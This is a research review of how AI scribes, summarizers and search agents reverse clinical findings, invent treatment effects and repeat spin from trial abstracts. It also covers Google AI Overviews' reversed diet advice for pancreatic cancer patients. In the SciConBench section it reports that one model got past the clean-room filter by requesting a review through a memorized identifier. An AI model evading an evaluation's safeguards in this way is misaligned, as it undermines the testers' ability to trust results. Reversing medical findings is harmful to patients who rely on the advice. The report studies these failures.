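|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured instructions | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8 | Revised template and style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 11 | Fixed fields for a record system, similar style rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |
| 5 | List of facts first, then the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The style rules in experiment 8 included an instruction to state all important negations, such as "the patient has no fever", and major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1. That instruction may not explain the drop, because the new prompt also had a different template, allowed the model to mark a problem's status as "unknown", and required it to record whether the patient had drug allergies. The drop could also be due to chance, since a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur about 38% of the time if the two prompts were equally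 good. The counts also cover major hallucinations of every type, and perhaps none of the five was a negation.

A second series of prompts included the same line about negations, again with other changes, and total hallucinations went from 4 to 3. The line is mainly meant to prevent omitted denials, not false ones. Including more denials makes a note more complete, but it also creates more opportunities for a false one.

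The increase from 4 to 25 in experiment 5 is much harder to attribute to chance, unless a few bad notes account for most of it. Minor hallucinations also rose, from 5 to 29. The prompt differed from experiment 3's in other ways, but experiment 5 also did worse than the team's original prompt. One reason may be that a spoken "no" means nothing without its question, so a model that turns a conversation into separate facts has to restate every answer. The totals can't confirm this because they don't separate negations from other errors.

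### Commercial scribes in 2026

AI scribes turn a consultation into a draft note for the doctor to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 142 consultations, including all 57 from PriMock57, and collected 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors. Then Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every candidate error that looked important enough, and a third model settled ties. The researchers sell evaluation tools but did not use their own products in this study.

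At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. One search, which looked only for flipped polarity, produced 167 candidates for the reviewing models to check. Of these, 24 survived, so at most 4.2% of the notes contained a surviving polarity error. A search for confusion between left and right produced 35 candidates, of which 4 survived.

These counts depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review all the candidate errors from a fifth of the notes again, this time accepting anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and was at least 63% in every category large enough to measure, including polarity. At 63%, more than 100 of the 167 polarity candidates would count, or about 19 for every 100 notes.

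Two clinicians agreed that 32 of the 33 surviving errors they were shown were real. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real, so the strict count is probably too low. Asgari and colleagues' figure of about 12 negations per 100 notes falls between the strict and lenient estimates. The methods differ too much to tell whether scribes have improved since GPT-4.

The remaining errors included 16 false denials of swelling or redness, all from four consultations. In one case, the patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found them swollen and red, but the note recorded that the patient denied swelling and redness. As in the earlier study, denials of things nobody had asked about were classified as fabrications.

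Fox and colleagues also describe an error that they say is not a negation error. A doctor proposed a thumb splint called a spica and immediately took it back, saying "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the products recorded the spica as delivered care, one with the words "Thumb spica applied". This is a reversal by the definition used here, because the notes record a treatment that the doctor had ruled out. It is also the error one would expect if a model dropped the "not".

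Two of the three products worked from audio, so some of their errors may come from misheard words. These errors affect the patient in the same way as summarizing errors, but a better summarizer would not fix them.

### Radiology reports and other records

Many audits cannot measure reversals because they have no separate category for them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, physicians checked AI drafts of their own notes for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. The hallucination category could include reversed answers along with other errors, such as invented appointments.

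Radiology reports often have to say which side of the body a finding is on. Confusing left with right is similar to reversing a finding because it replaces a word with its opposite, although it does not strictly change direction or polarity. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) found that this error was the most common hallucination in summaries of stroke treatment.

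Researchers trained seven small models on 1,900 German reports on mechanical thrombectomy, in which doctors pull a clot out of a blocked brain artery. They then checked the four best models' summaries of another 100 reports by hand. For each model, 23% to 25% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Of the 114 hallucinations, 51 gave the wrong side. When a summary named a side, it was fully correct only 70% to 79% of the time.

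Eminovic and colleagues give an example of a summary that described a successful procedure as unsuccessful, but they don't report how often this happened. In an example of the opposite error, the findings described a bleed during the procedure that stopped by itself, but all four models wrote that there had been no complication. The models may have picked up the phrase from the training reports, some of which had incomplete summaries. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory, so larger models might do much better.

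ChatGPT did better in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, where four neuroradiologists found no hallucinations in summaries of 30 reports. But with only 30 summaries, the true hallucination rate could still be almost 10%. The radiologists also said in 18% of their responses that a summary underemphasized findings, which can mislead a patient even when no finding is reversed.

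Studies of other records have found a few clear reversals among many more invented details. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found two wrong examination findings. In one, the summary called a HINTS exam (an eye-movement test that helps tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem) positive when it was negative. Reviewers also found an abnormal pelvic scan reported as normal and a patient who had never smoked described as a former smoker. By comparison, the summaries filled in redacted text 15 times and invented follow-up appointment details 11 times.

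*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that uses video and sound to record a patient's medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, including one clear reversal in which it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. Similarly, most hallucinations in the patient summaries in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) were unsupported by the source rather than contradicted by it.

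The share of hallucinations that are negations varies with the type of document. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, researchers at a Japanese hospital graded AI-assisted discharge summaries using the four categories from Asgari and colleagues. They found 19 hallucinations, none of them negations. If negations had made up 29% of hallucinations, as they did in the GPT-4 notes, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 700. Rehabilitation records may contain fewer yes-or-no answers.

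A summary can also invent a direction where the record has none. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary said a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug "due to worsening control". The doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worse.

More of the published examples report a present finding as absent than the reverse, including the missed symptoms, the swollen knees, the bleed and the prawn allergy. Stock phrases such as "no known allergies" could be part of the reason, since one phrase can rule out many things at once. But researchers choose examples to illustrate a type of error, and none of these studies reports separate rates for the two directions.

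### Mistakes in clinicians' own notes

Doctors make mistakes in notes too. In experiment 17, several of Tortus AI's clinicians wrote notes from the same kind of transcript. Their notes had slightly more major hallucinations than those from experiment 8, but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note.

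In another company's comparison, which Fox and colleagues review, Palm and colleagues (2025) reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. These comparisons count errors of every kind, so they can't show whether a model reverses answers more often than a doctor does.

### Does literal checking inflate the count?

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that strict checking greatly exaggerates the errors in clinical notes. They work for Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software. An AI judge compared notes with transcripts of 100 consultations. When told to flag anything not explicitly stated, it found an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% when the judge was told to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences and was given medical reference material.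 Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

The strict judge even flagged correct denials. One patient reported no trouble swallowing and no blood in the stool, and the note recorded that the patient "denies dysphagia, melena, hematochezia". This means the same thing, but the judge flagged it because the medical terms were not in the transcript. Such a judge would greatly overcount false negations.

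The objection is much weaker for clear reversals, because nobody could reasonably infer "no fever" from "I have a fever". In the one consultation that Vachhani and colleagues work through claim by claim, both versions of the judge flagged an allergy that contradicted the patient's answer. The doctors in the GPT-4 study were also sometimes very literal. They marked one clinical assessment as a hallucination while noting that it was accurate, but they classed it as a fabrication, so it is not one of the 56 negations.

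Invented denials are harder to assess. Doctors often write "in no acute distress" when a patient's vital signs are normal, and the more lenient judge accepts the phrase even if nobody said it. A checker that allows this will also pass some denials that nobody verified, and the next doctor to read the note cannot tell them from denials the patient actually made.

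## How often do models get the direction of a treatment effect wrong?

In tests against expert reviews of medical evidence, language models often reach a different conclusion about what a treatment does. Few of the errors that researchers describe in detail are clear reversals of the effect's direction. More often, the model and the experts disagree about whether there is an effect or how certain it is.

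Most of the evidence on this question comes from two benchmarks that take their correct answers from Cochrane reviews. In MedEvidence, by Polzak and colleagues, a model is given the trials behind a review and has to state the direction of effect. In SciConBench, by Jung and colleagues, an AI agent searches the web and writes its own conclusion. The Cochrane reviewers' judgement can differ from what an individual trial reported, so a model can summarize a trial faithfully and still be marked wrong.

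### How reviewers settle on a direction

Reviewers collect the trials that compare the same treatments on the same outcome, take an effect size from each, and usually pool these into a weighted average. For risk ratios they average the logarithms:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the log risk ratio in trial $i$, $s_i$ is its standard error, and $\tau^2$ is an estimate of how much the true effect varies from trial to trial.

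Polzak and colleagues reprint an example with two trials of Shanchol, a cholera vaccine. After two years, the log risk ratio was –1.43 in one trial and –0.60 in the other (risk ratios of 0.24 and 0.55), with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.15. The results differ so much that the estimated variance between trials, $\tau^2$, is 0.33. This is far larger than either squared standard error, so the trials get nearly equal weights of 50.8% and 49.2%. The weighted average is –1.02, a risk ratio of 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.81. If the reviewers had assumed that both trials measured the same effect, the interval would have been 0.27 to 0.38.

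The whole interval is below 1, so the answer is "lower". If an interval includes 1, the answer could be "no difference" or "uncertain", depending on how good the reviewers judge the evidence to be. Cochrane reviewers rate their certainty on the GRADE scale, from high to very low. In the review of daily coronavirus testing in schools, the reviewers called the result uncertain partly because of the missing staff tests and partly because the interval was wide and included no effect.

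A model summarizing one trial can often copy the direction of the effect from the abstract. To combine several trials, it has to find the right comparison in each, weigh the results and decide how much to trust them. Counting the trials that found a significant effect is unreliable, because a small trial can miss a real effect. Polzak and colleagues gave 24 models seven studies and a question about giving antibiotics before breast cancer surgery. Some of the studies found significantly fewer infections with antibiotics, and others found no significant difference. The reviewers concluded that antibiotics lowered the infection rate, but only 2 of the 24 models gave that answer.

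### Results on MedEvidence

Three annotators wrote the 284 MedEvidence questions from the findings of 100 reviews. They kept a question only if trials making up at least 75% of the weight in the pooled result gave usable figures. The models received a trial's full text if it was freely available and its abstract otherwise.

DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Random guessing among the five options would get 20%. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly. All 24 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

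Recall, the share of questions with a given correct answer that a model gets right, was highest when the answer was "higher" or "lower", which are the questions where a strict reversal is possible. It was somewhat lower for "no difference" and "insufficient data", and lowest for "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly.

Some answers were marked wrong only because of their formatting. Polzak and colleagues accepted an answer only if it exactly matched one of the five options, and eight models broke the required format more than 40% of the time. DeepSeek V3 correctly concluded that cleaning the umbilical cord with an antiseptic lowered newborn deaths, but it got no credit because it put its answer in bold. Formatting explains only part of the low scores, since on average only 58.1% of the answers in a valid format were correct.

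More detailed instructions did not reliably improve accuracy. Polzak and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to act as a Cochrane reviewer, summarize each study's design, and grade its evidence. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

### Which of the errors were reversals?

For each model, Polzak and colleagues cross-tabulated the correct answers with the model's answers. They also averaged these tables over the models with at least 40% accuracy, which excludes those that mostly failed on format. They point out that, in the averages, models rarely answered "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". Neither pattern involves turning "higher" into "lower" or the reverse, and Polzak and colleagues do not calculate from the tables how often models made such reversals.

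They do discuss six questions that DeepSeek V3 got wrong, which show how varied the errors are.

| Question | Reviewers' answer | DeepSeek V3's answer | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera cases, two vaccine doses against placebo | Lower | Higher | **Reversal** |
| Fatigue, methylphenidate against placebo | No difference | Lower | Invented direction |
| Coronavirus infections, daily testing against isolation | Uncertain | No difference | False null |
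| Cysts after surgery, drainage against no drainage | No difference | Uncertain | Added doubt |
| Stroke prevention, closing a hole in the heart against drugs | No difference | Uncertain | Added doubt |
| Newborn deaths, antiseptic against dry cord care | Lower | Lower | Format only |

Polzak and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate different kinds of question, so one reversal in six is not an estimate of how common reversals are. But the reversal shows how a model can get the direction of an effect wrong without misreading any numbers.

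The question was about two doses of the vaccine Dukoral, with or without a booster, compared with placebo. One of the two trials had found no protection after two years from two doses alone, but 61% protection with a booster. DeepSeek V3 reported both figures correctly, but then compared two doses with two doses plus a booster, rather than with placebo. It answered that the risk was "higher", which is true of that comparison. The pooled result was a 76% reduction in cases, and 15 of the 24 models got the direction right.

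DeepSeek V3 got the stroke question wrong in a different way. Three trials had found no significant benefit in their main analyses, which counted every patient in the group they were assigned to. One trial did find a benefit in two further analyses, based on the treatment patients received or completed. The model treated these results as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". Cochrane reviewers usually rely on the first kind of analysis, because patients who complete a treatment may differ from those who drop out.

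### When there is only one trial

Models did not do much better on questions that depend on a single trial, which suggests that combining trials is not their main difficulty. No model reached 60% accuracy on these questions, and Polzak and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and the number of trials.

The reviewers sometimes rejected the interpretation in a trial's report, so this result does not mean that models misread the direction of a single trial 40% of the time. In the trial behind the methylphenidate question, for example, fatigue fell significantly from its starting level in people with Parkinson's disease who took the drug, but not in those who took a placebo. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug lowered fatigue, but the reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference.

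The change within each group and the difference between groups can both be calculated correctly and still suggest different conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fatigue falls by 6 points on the drug and 4 points on placebo, each with a standard error of 2.5. The first drop is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02) and the second is not (p ≈ 0.11). But the drug's advantage is only 2 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, which is far from significant (p ≈ 0.57). An abstract that reports only the first two results makes the drug look effective, and so does a model's summary that repeats them.

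Reviewers can also distrust a trial because it is too small. In a study of 87 premature babies, two babies in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. The reviewers called the effect uncertain, and only DeepSeek V3 gave the same answer. "No significant difference" would have been an accurate summary of the study.

The models rarely got the direction wrong when a trial's result was clear and the reviewers accepted it. One question asked whether anti-inflammatory drugs gave children with ear infections more pain relief than placebo. The trial reported that 7% of children on ibuprofen were still in pain after 48 hours, compared with 25% on placebo. To answer "higher", a model had to recognize that a lower figure for pain means more relief. All but one of the 24 models got this right, and the exception was a small medical model that never answered any question in the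 right format. So models can handle an outcome whose direction is the opposite of the question's, at least in simple cases.

DeepSeek V3's overall results are consistent with this. Polzak and colleagues gave it each trial separately and recorded whether its answer matched the reviewers'. When given all the trials together, it was right 92% of the time if it had matched the reviewers on every separate trial, and 41% of the time if it had matched on none. The comparison is partly circular, because the same model answered both times, but it suggests that models struggle most when the reviewers' conclusion is not already in the individual reports.

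These figures don't give a reversal rate for single trials. To measure it, researchers would need to compare the model's answer with the direction each trial reported and, separately, with the direction reviewers accepted.

### Agents that search the web

SciConBench is closer to how people use AI for health questions, because the model has to find the evidence and write a paragraph about it. Jung and colleagues turned the objectives of Cochrane reviews into questions and used the reviewers' conclusions as the reference answers. The collection had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026. For the main test, they used 268 reviews published after every tested model's training cutoff.

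An agent with web access could find the review and copy its conclusion, so Jung and colleagues built a filter between the agent and the web, which they call a clean room. It removes Cochrane's own pages, search results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their headings, and anything newer than the review. In a manual check of 150 search results and web pages, the filter caught every copy of a reference review, but some indirect leaks, such as news coverage, got through. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, bypassed the filter by requesting a review from a medical database using an identifier it had memorized. The researchers then blocked that method.

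GPT-5.4 mini checked the atomic facts in each answer against the review. If an answer has $n$ facts, of which the review supports $s$ and contradicts $c$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s}{n}\left(1 - \frac{c}{n}\right).$$

Recall here is the share of the reviewers' facts that the answer covers. The overall score, F1, combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

The best of the original eight systems, o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.508 on the open web and 0.337 in the clean room. On a newer set of 185 reviews, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room, and the other six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers, those conclusions scored 0.95, so the scoring method does not cause the low scores.

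But F1 barely reflects errors of direction. Suppose an answer contains 20 facts. The review supports 10 and doesn't mention the other 10, so precision is 0.5. If one of the unsupported facts instead contradicts the review, precision falls only to 0.475. The penalty is the same whether that fact reverses the main finding or exaggerates a minor one. GPT-6.1 Sol's higher score could come from covering more of the evidence, so it doesn't show that the model reverses fewer findings.

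### Why a contradiction rate is not a reversal rate

Jung and colleagues also report that the share of answers with at least one fact that contradicted the review ranged from 44.8% to 84.0% across systems and settings. These figures are high, but they depend heavily on answer length.

| System | Facts checked | Facts contradicted | Answers with a contradiction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, open web | 14,378 | 4.3% | 84.0% | 0.344 |
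| DR Tulu, clean room | 4,209 | 5.3% | 44.8% | 0.145 |
| Google AI Overview | 4,404 | 5.5% | 56.3% | 0.384 |
| Google AI Mode | 4,661 | 6.2% | 59.0% | 0.361 |
| OpenEvidence | 7,584 | 3.0% | 50.8% | 0.522 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest share of answers with a contradiction, and DR Tulu, a small open research agent, has the lowest. But DR Tulu contradicted the review slightly more often per fact. GPT-5.1 wrote about 54 facts per answer and DR Tulu about 16, so GPT-5.1 had many more chances to get something wrong.

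A second problem is that the guidelines for the medical annotators define contradiction broadly. They count statements that are the opposite of the review's, but also any that overstate or overgeneralize its findings. An answer that says a treatment "reduces" deaths when the reviewers wrote "may reduce" could count as a contradiction, even though the direction is right.

Checkers also disagree about the labels. Two doctors independently labelled 129 facts as supported, not supported or contradicted, and gave the same label 69% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with each doctor about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. After a third doctor settled the disagreements, only 19 of the 129 facts were labelled contradicted, too few to measure precisely how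 well the model recognizes contradictions.

Even a low rate of labelling errors matters in long answers. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of facts as contradictions, and did so independently, an answer with 50 facts would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The rates per fact are therefore more informative than the rates per answer.

Even an accurate contradiction rate could be higher or lower than the reversal rate, because the two have different denominators. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 facts contradict the review, a contradiction rate of 6%, and that 300 of the 1,000 concern findings with a definite direction. The reversal rate is then 2% if 6 of the contradictions are reversals, and 10% if 30 are.

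Jung and colleagues say that models "often invert treatment effects", but they base this on a manual reading of 30 answers and give no count. Their category for wrong directions also includes errors other than reversals. The one example they print for it, an answer about surgery after a brain haemorrhage, may not be a clear mistake. The agent was describing trials of early open surgery, while the reviewers had considered clot-removal surgery more generally, so both statements could be true.

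Another of their examples does change the direction of a finding, although they classify it under evidence quality. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, reduced the incidence of cardiovascular disease. The reviewers had found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, so in this report's terms the error is an invented direction.

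Such errors may be common. Jung and colleagues also read the full working logs of 20 randomly chosen runs and found failures in combining the evidence in 18 of them. Typical failures included claiming that a treatment works when the evidence was "insufficient" or "very uncertain", sometimes after the agent had found the Cochrane review itself. The sample is small, but the finding is consistent with models' reluctance to answer "uncertain effect" on MedEvidence.

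### Google's summaries and OpenEvidence

Three of the systems in the table are products that people already use. Google AI Overview is the summary above ordinary search results, AI Mode is Google's chatbot-style search, and OpenEvidence is a service for doctors. Jung and colleagues asked each the same 268 questions without the clean room, so all three could have found the reviews.

OpenEvidence did best, with 3.0% of its facts contradicting the review, about half the rate of Google's products. It also covered 52% of the reviewers' findings, compared with about a third for Google's products. But its answers were longer, and half of them still contained a contradiction.

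The audit's questions used the precise language of a research review, and each came with an instruction to write a paragraph on the strengths, limitations and contradictions of the evidence. It did not test ordinary searches. Someone who types "is surgery worth it after a stroke" will get a different kind of answer. A shorter summary would contain fewer facts that could be wrong, but it might leave out the uncertainty.

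### Reversed diet advice for cancer patients

In the best-known public case of reversed health advice, Google's AI Overviews told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Guardian reporters had run health searches and shown the results to charities and medical experts. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect", according to Search Engine Journal. Google replied that the vast majority of AI Overviews were factual and helpful. It later turned the feature off for certain medical searches, the South African site Stuff (2026) reported.

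Pancreatic Cancer UK has since described the same error in ChatGPT and Gemini. Its *How to use AI safely* says that staff have seen both tell people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods and dairy, the opposite of dietitians' advice. The charity's slides for patients, *Pancreatic cancer diet and you* (2026), list the low-fat diet among myths that patients may have seen online or through AI, and explain that fats and sugars help them keep up their weight and strength.

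This makes it less likely that the original report rested on one misleading screenshot, as Google had argued in its defence. The confirmation is not fully independent, because the same charity had advised The Guardian. The chatbots' answers are also unpublished. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, relies on the press coverage and adds no evidence.

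Several products gave similar advice, which suggests a common cause. General healthy-eating advice often recommends less fat, so the models may have applied a familiar rule to patients for whom it is wrong. That would fit the experiments in which models favoured what they had learned over a surprising document. The models may instead have repeated web pages that gave the wrong advice, as with the original Google summary.

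Public cases can't show how often this happens either. Menczer (2026) notes in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI advice harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. The pancreatic cancer advice became known because journalists ran the searches themselves and asked specialists to check the answers.

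## Do summaries turn null results into benefits?

Trial reports often spin null results as good news, and language models tend to repeat that spin in their summaries. The evidence that models repeat spin is fairly strong, though it comes mostly from models released in 2024 or earlier. There is much less evidence on how often models add spin to a report that had none.

### What counts as spin

Researchers normally name a primary outcome before a trial begins, and use it to judge whether the treatment worked. They also record secondary outcomes and may look separately at subgroups, such as women or older patients. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues defined spin as reporting that, whether deliberately or not, highlights a treatment's benefit despite a nonsignificant primary outcome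 or distracts readers from that outcome.

A report can make a null result look like a benefit by leaving out the outcome that failed or by emphasizing a secondary outcome that succeeded. It can also draw a conclusion that its statistics don't support, or extend a result to patients unlike those in the trial. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) uses this grouping, which comes from earlier work on medical reviews.

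Secondary outcomes create many opportunities for spin because a trial has so many of them. If researchers test a useless drug on ten unrelated secondary outcomes, they have about a 22% chance of finding a significant benefit on at least one.

### Spin in published trials

Boutron's team examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clear primary outcome and a nonsignificant result. The abstract's conclusion contained spin in 42 of those 72.

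Later audits of single specialties found much the same. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers heart disease, *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) covers allergy and immunology, and *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) covers myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

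| Trials with a null primary outcome | Where the auditors looked | Reports with spin |
|---|---|---|
| All specialties, 2006 | Conclusion of the abstract | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| Heart disease | Whole abstract | 53 of 93 (57%) |
| Allergy and immunology | Title and abstract | 35 of 66 (53%) |
| Myeloma | Whole report | 14 of 22 (64%) |

Spin appeared in 25 of 71 myeloma trials (35%), a lower share than the 58% from 2006. But 46 of the 71 had met their primary outcome, which left less reason for spin, and only 9 of those 46 had any. Comparing the two percentages would wrongly suggest that reporting had improved.

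Most of the myeloma reports with spin did not contradict their own results. Singstock and colleagues judged that the conclusion agreed with the primary result in 63 of the 71 reports, which must include at least 17 of the 25 with spin. The spin was in the tone, with words such as "encouraging" or "trend toward improvement". One report called a drug combination an important option although its hazard ratio was 0.847 with a P value of .477. In allergy and immunology, the most common form of spin was a claim of benefit based on a secondary outcome.

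These rates depend on the reviewers' judgement. The two reviewers in Hamdan and colleagues agreed substantially but not completely (Cohen's kappa 0.67). Rates in other specialties range from 23% to 93%.

Giving a model the whole article instead of the abstract may not help much. In the 2006 sample, half of the main texts also had spin in their conclusions. In the heart disease sample, 67% of main texts contained spin somewhere, compared with 57% of abstracts.

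### A favourable conclusion from a null result

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a published breast-cancer abstract alongside a neutral rewrite by Boutron's team. The 400 women in the trial took either treatment A (fulvestrant) or comparator B (anastrozole) after an earlier hormone treatment had failed. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed.

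The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events happen in two groups, was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, P = .43). This means that cancers progressed at an 8% lower rate with treatment A, but the interval runs from 26% lower to 14% higher, so this is a null result.

| | Published abstract | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Primary result in words | A was "as effective as" B | A was "not more effective than" B |
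| Results in this version only | Among responders, responses lasted 19.0 months with A and 10.8 with B | 35.4% of women died with A and 33.5% with B |
| Conclusion | A was "at least as effective", with end points "slightly favoring" it | A was "not more effective" |

Both versions give the same hazard ratio, interval and P value. The favourable conclusion depends on which results the reader sees, not on any false number. The 19.0 and 10.8 months come only from women whose tumours responded, 17.5% of each group or about 70 of the 400. Comparing responders also undoes the randomization, because the treatment affects who responds. An analysis of all the women did find longer responses with treatment A, and the neutral rewrite keeps that result, but it is a secondary outcome.

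Claiming that a treatment is "at least as effective" requires a different test, called a non-inferiority test. Researchers decide in advance how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. The abstract doesn't give this limit. The interval reaches 1.14, so Treatment A would pass if the limit had been 1.25 but fail if it had been 1.10.

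Suppose a model summarizes the published abstract as "treatment A works at least as well and may be slightly better". The summary matches the abstract's conclusion but includes a direction of effect that the trial's primary result doesn't support. Someone who checks the summary against only the abstract would probably approve it.

The neutral wording can also mislead. Many readers will take "not more effective" as proof that the drug offers no advantage, which a null result can't provide. This error is the opposite of spin, and it is also common in print. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* examined 120 treatment comparisons in 94 reports and found that the conclusions on 65 of the comparisons stated that there was no benefit. Only 3 of the 94 reports mentioned uncertainty when drawing conclusions.

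### How much spin changes readers' minds

Boutron and colleagues tested the effect of spin on experts in a randomized trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They recruited 300 clinicians, most with experience running trials or assessing research. Half read a cancer trial abstract with spin, and half read a version rewritten without it. All the cancer trials had null primary outcomes.

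Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They did so even though they rated the trial's rigor 0.59 points lower, which may mean that some of them noticed something was wrong.

Patients seem easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (2019), 900 people, nearly all of them patients, read news stories about drug studies. Spin raised their ratings of benefit by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early studies in people and 2.3 for large randomized trials. Part of these increases may come from warnings the researchers added to the neutral stories, such as a statement that larger studies were needed.

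Doctors resist spin better when the abstract reports the main result. In a Japanese trial, researchers added the primary outcome to any abstract that lacked it, and an overstated conclusion then raised primary care doctors' ratings of benefit by only 0.07 points. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed data from the 286 doctors who had read overstated conclusions and found that 127 still rated the conclusion's validity 5 or more out of 10. Doctors who had led clinical research were much better at spotting an overstatement, but they also gave low ratings to more of the sound conclusions.

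### How much spin changes a model's ratings

Yun and colleagues repeated the 2014 experiment with 22 language models and all 30 pairs of abstracts. Boutron's team had kept each neutral version within 25 words of the original's length and replaced treatment names with labels such as "treatment A", so a model could not easily draw on its training data about the drug. Each model read one version at a time and rated the benefit from 0 to 10.

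Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. Ratings from all 22 models shifted more than the clinicians' average, and 21 models' ratings shifted more than 1.35 points, the top of the clinicians' confidence interval. For one abstract about cervical examinations, GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 with spin and 3 without.

Some shift in ratings could be reasonable, because the two versions contain slightly different facts, such as longer responses in one and deaths in the other. But the clinicians saw the same differences and changed their ratings much less.

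Models that could recognize spin were still influenced by it. When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, yet spin still raised its ratings of benefit by 2.50 points. It apparently did not use this ability unless the prompt mentioned spin.

Yun and colleagues therefore tried prompts that mentioned spin. Two told the model whether the abstract contained spin, one using the correct answer and the other using the model's own earlier verdict. A third asked the model to judge whether the abstract contained spin and rate the benefit together. They gave every prompt to all 22 models. The table shows how much spin still raised the benefit rating.

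| Prompt | Mean of 22 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | OpenBioLLM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 4.40 |
| With the model's own verdict | 2.59 | 1.63 | 1.93 | 3.83 |
| With the correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.93 |
| Verdict and rating together | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 3.03 |

Asking for both together brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o close to the clinicians' 0.71. But these prompts also told the models to be more sceptical of spun abstracts, so some of the improvement may just come from following that instruction. AlpaCare 7B, a small medical model, went from a shift of 6.05 to −1.29, so it then rated treatments lower when the abstract contained spin.

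In a second test, which used 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, the average shift was 1.99 points, and giving a model its own verdict made no difference. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions for this test and may have left in some of the spin, which would make the two versions more alike. No clinicians rated these abstracts, so the comparison with experts uses only the original 30 pairs, all about cancer.

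### Plain-language summaries of spun abstracts

Ratings of abstracts are only indirect evidence about summaries. Yun and colleagues also had all 22 models explain each abstract in language a ten-year-old could follow. Three of the models then rated the treatment's benefit from these summaries, as they had from the abstracts.

| Model giving the rating | Effect of spin in the abstract | Effect of the same spin after summarizing |
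|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

The two columns are almost identical. Yun and colleagues leave open whether models amplify spin, but by this measure the models' output contained about as much spin as the source text. Simplifying the text did not remove the spin, even though a short summary has less room for secondary outcomes.

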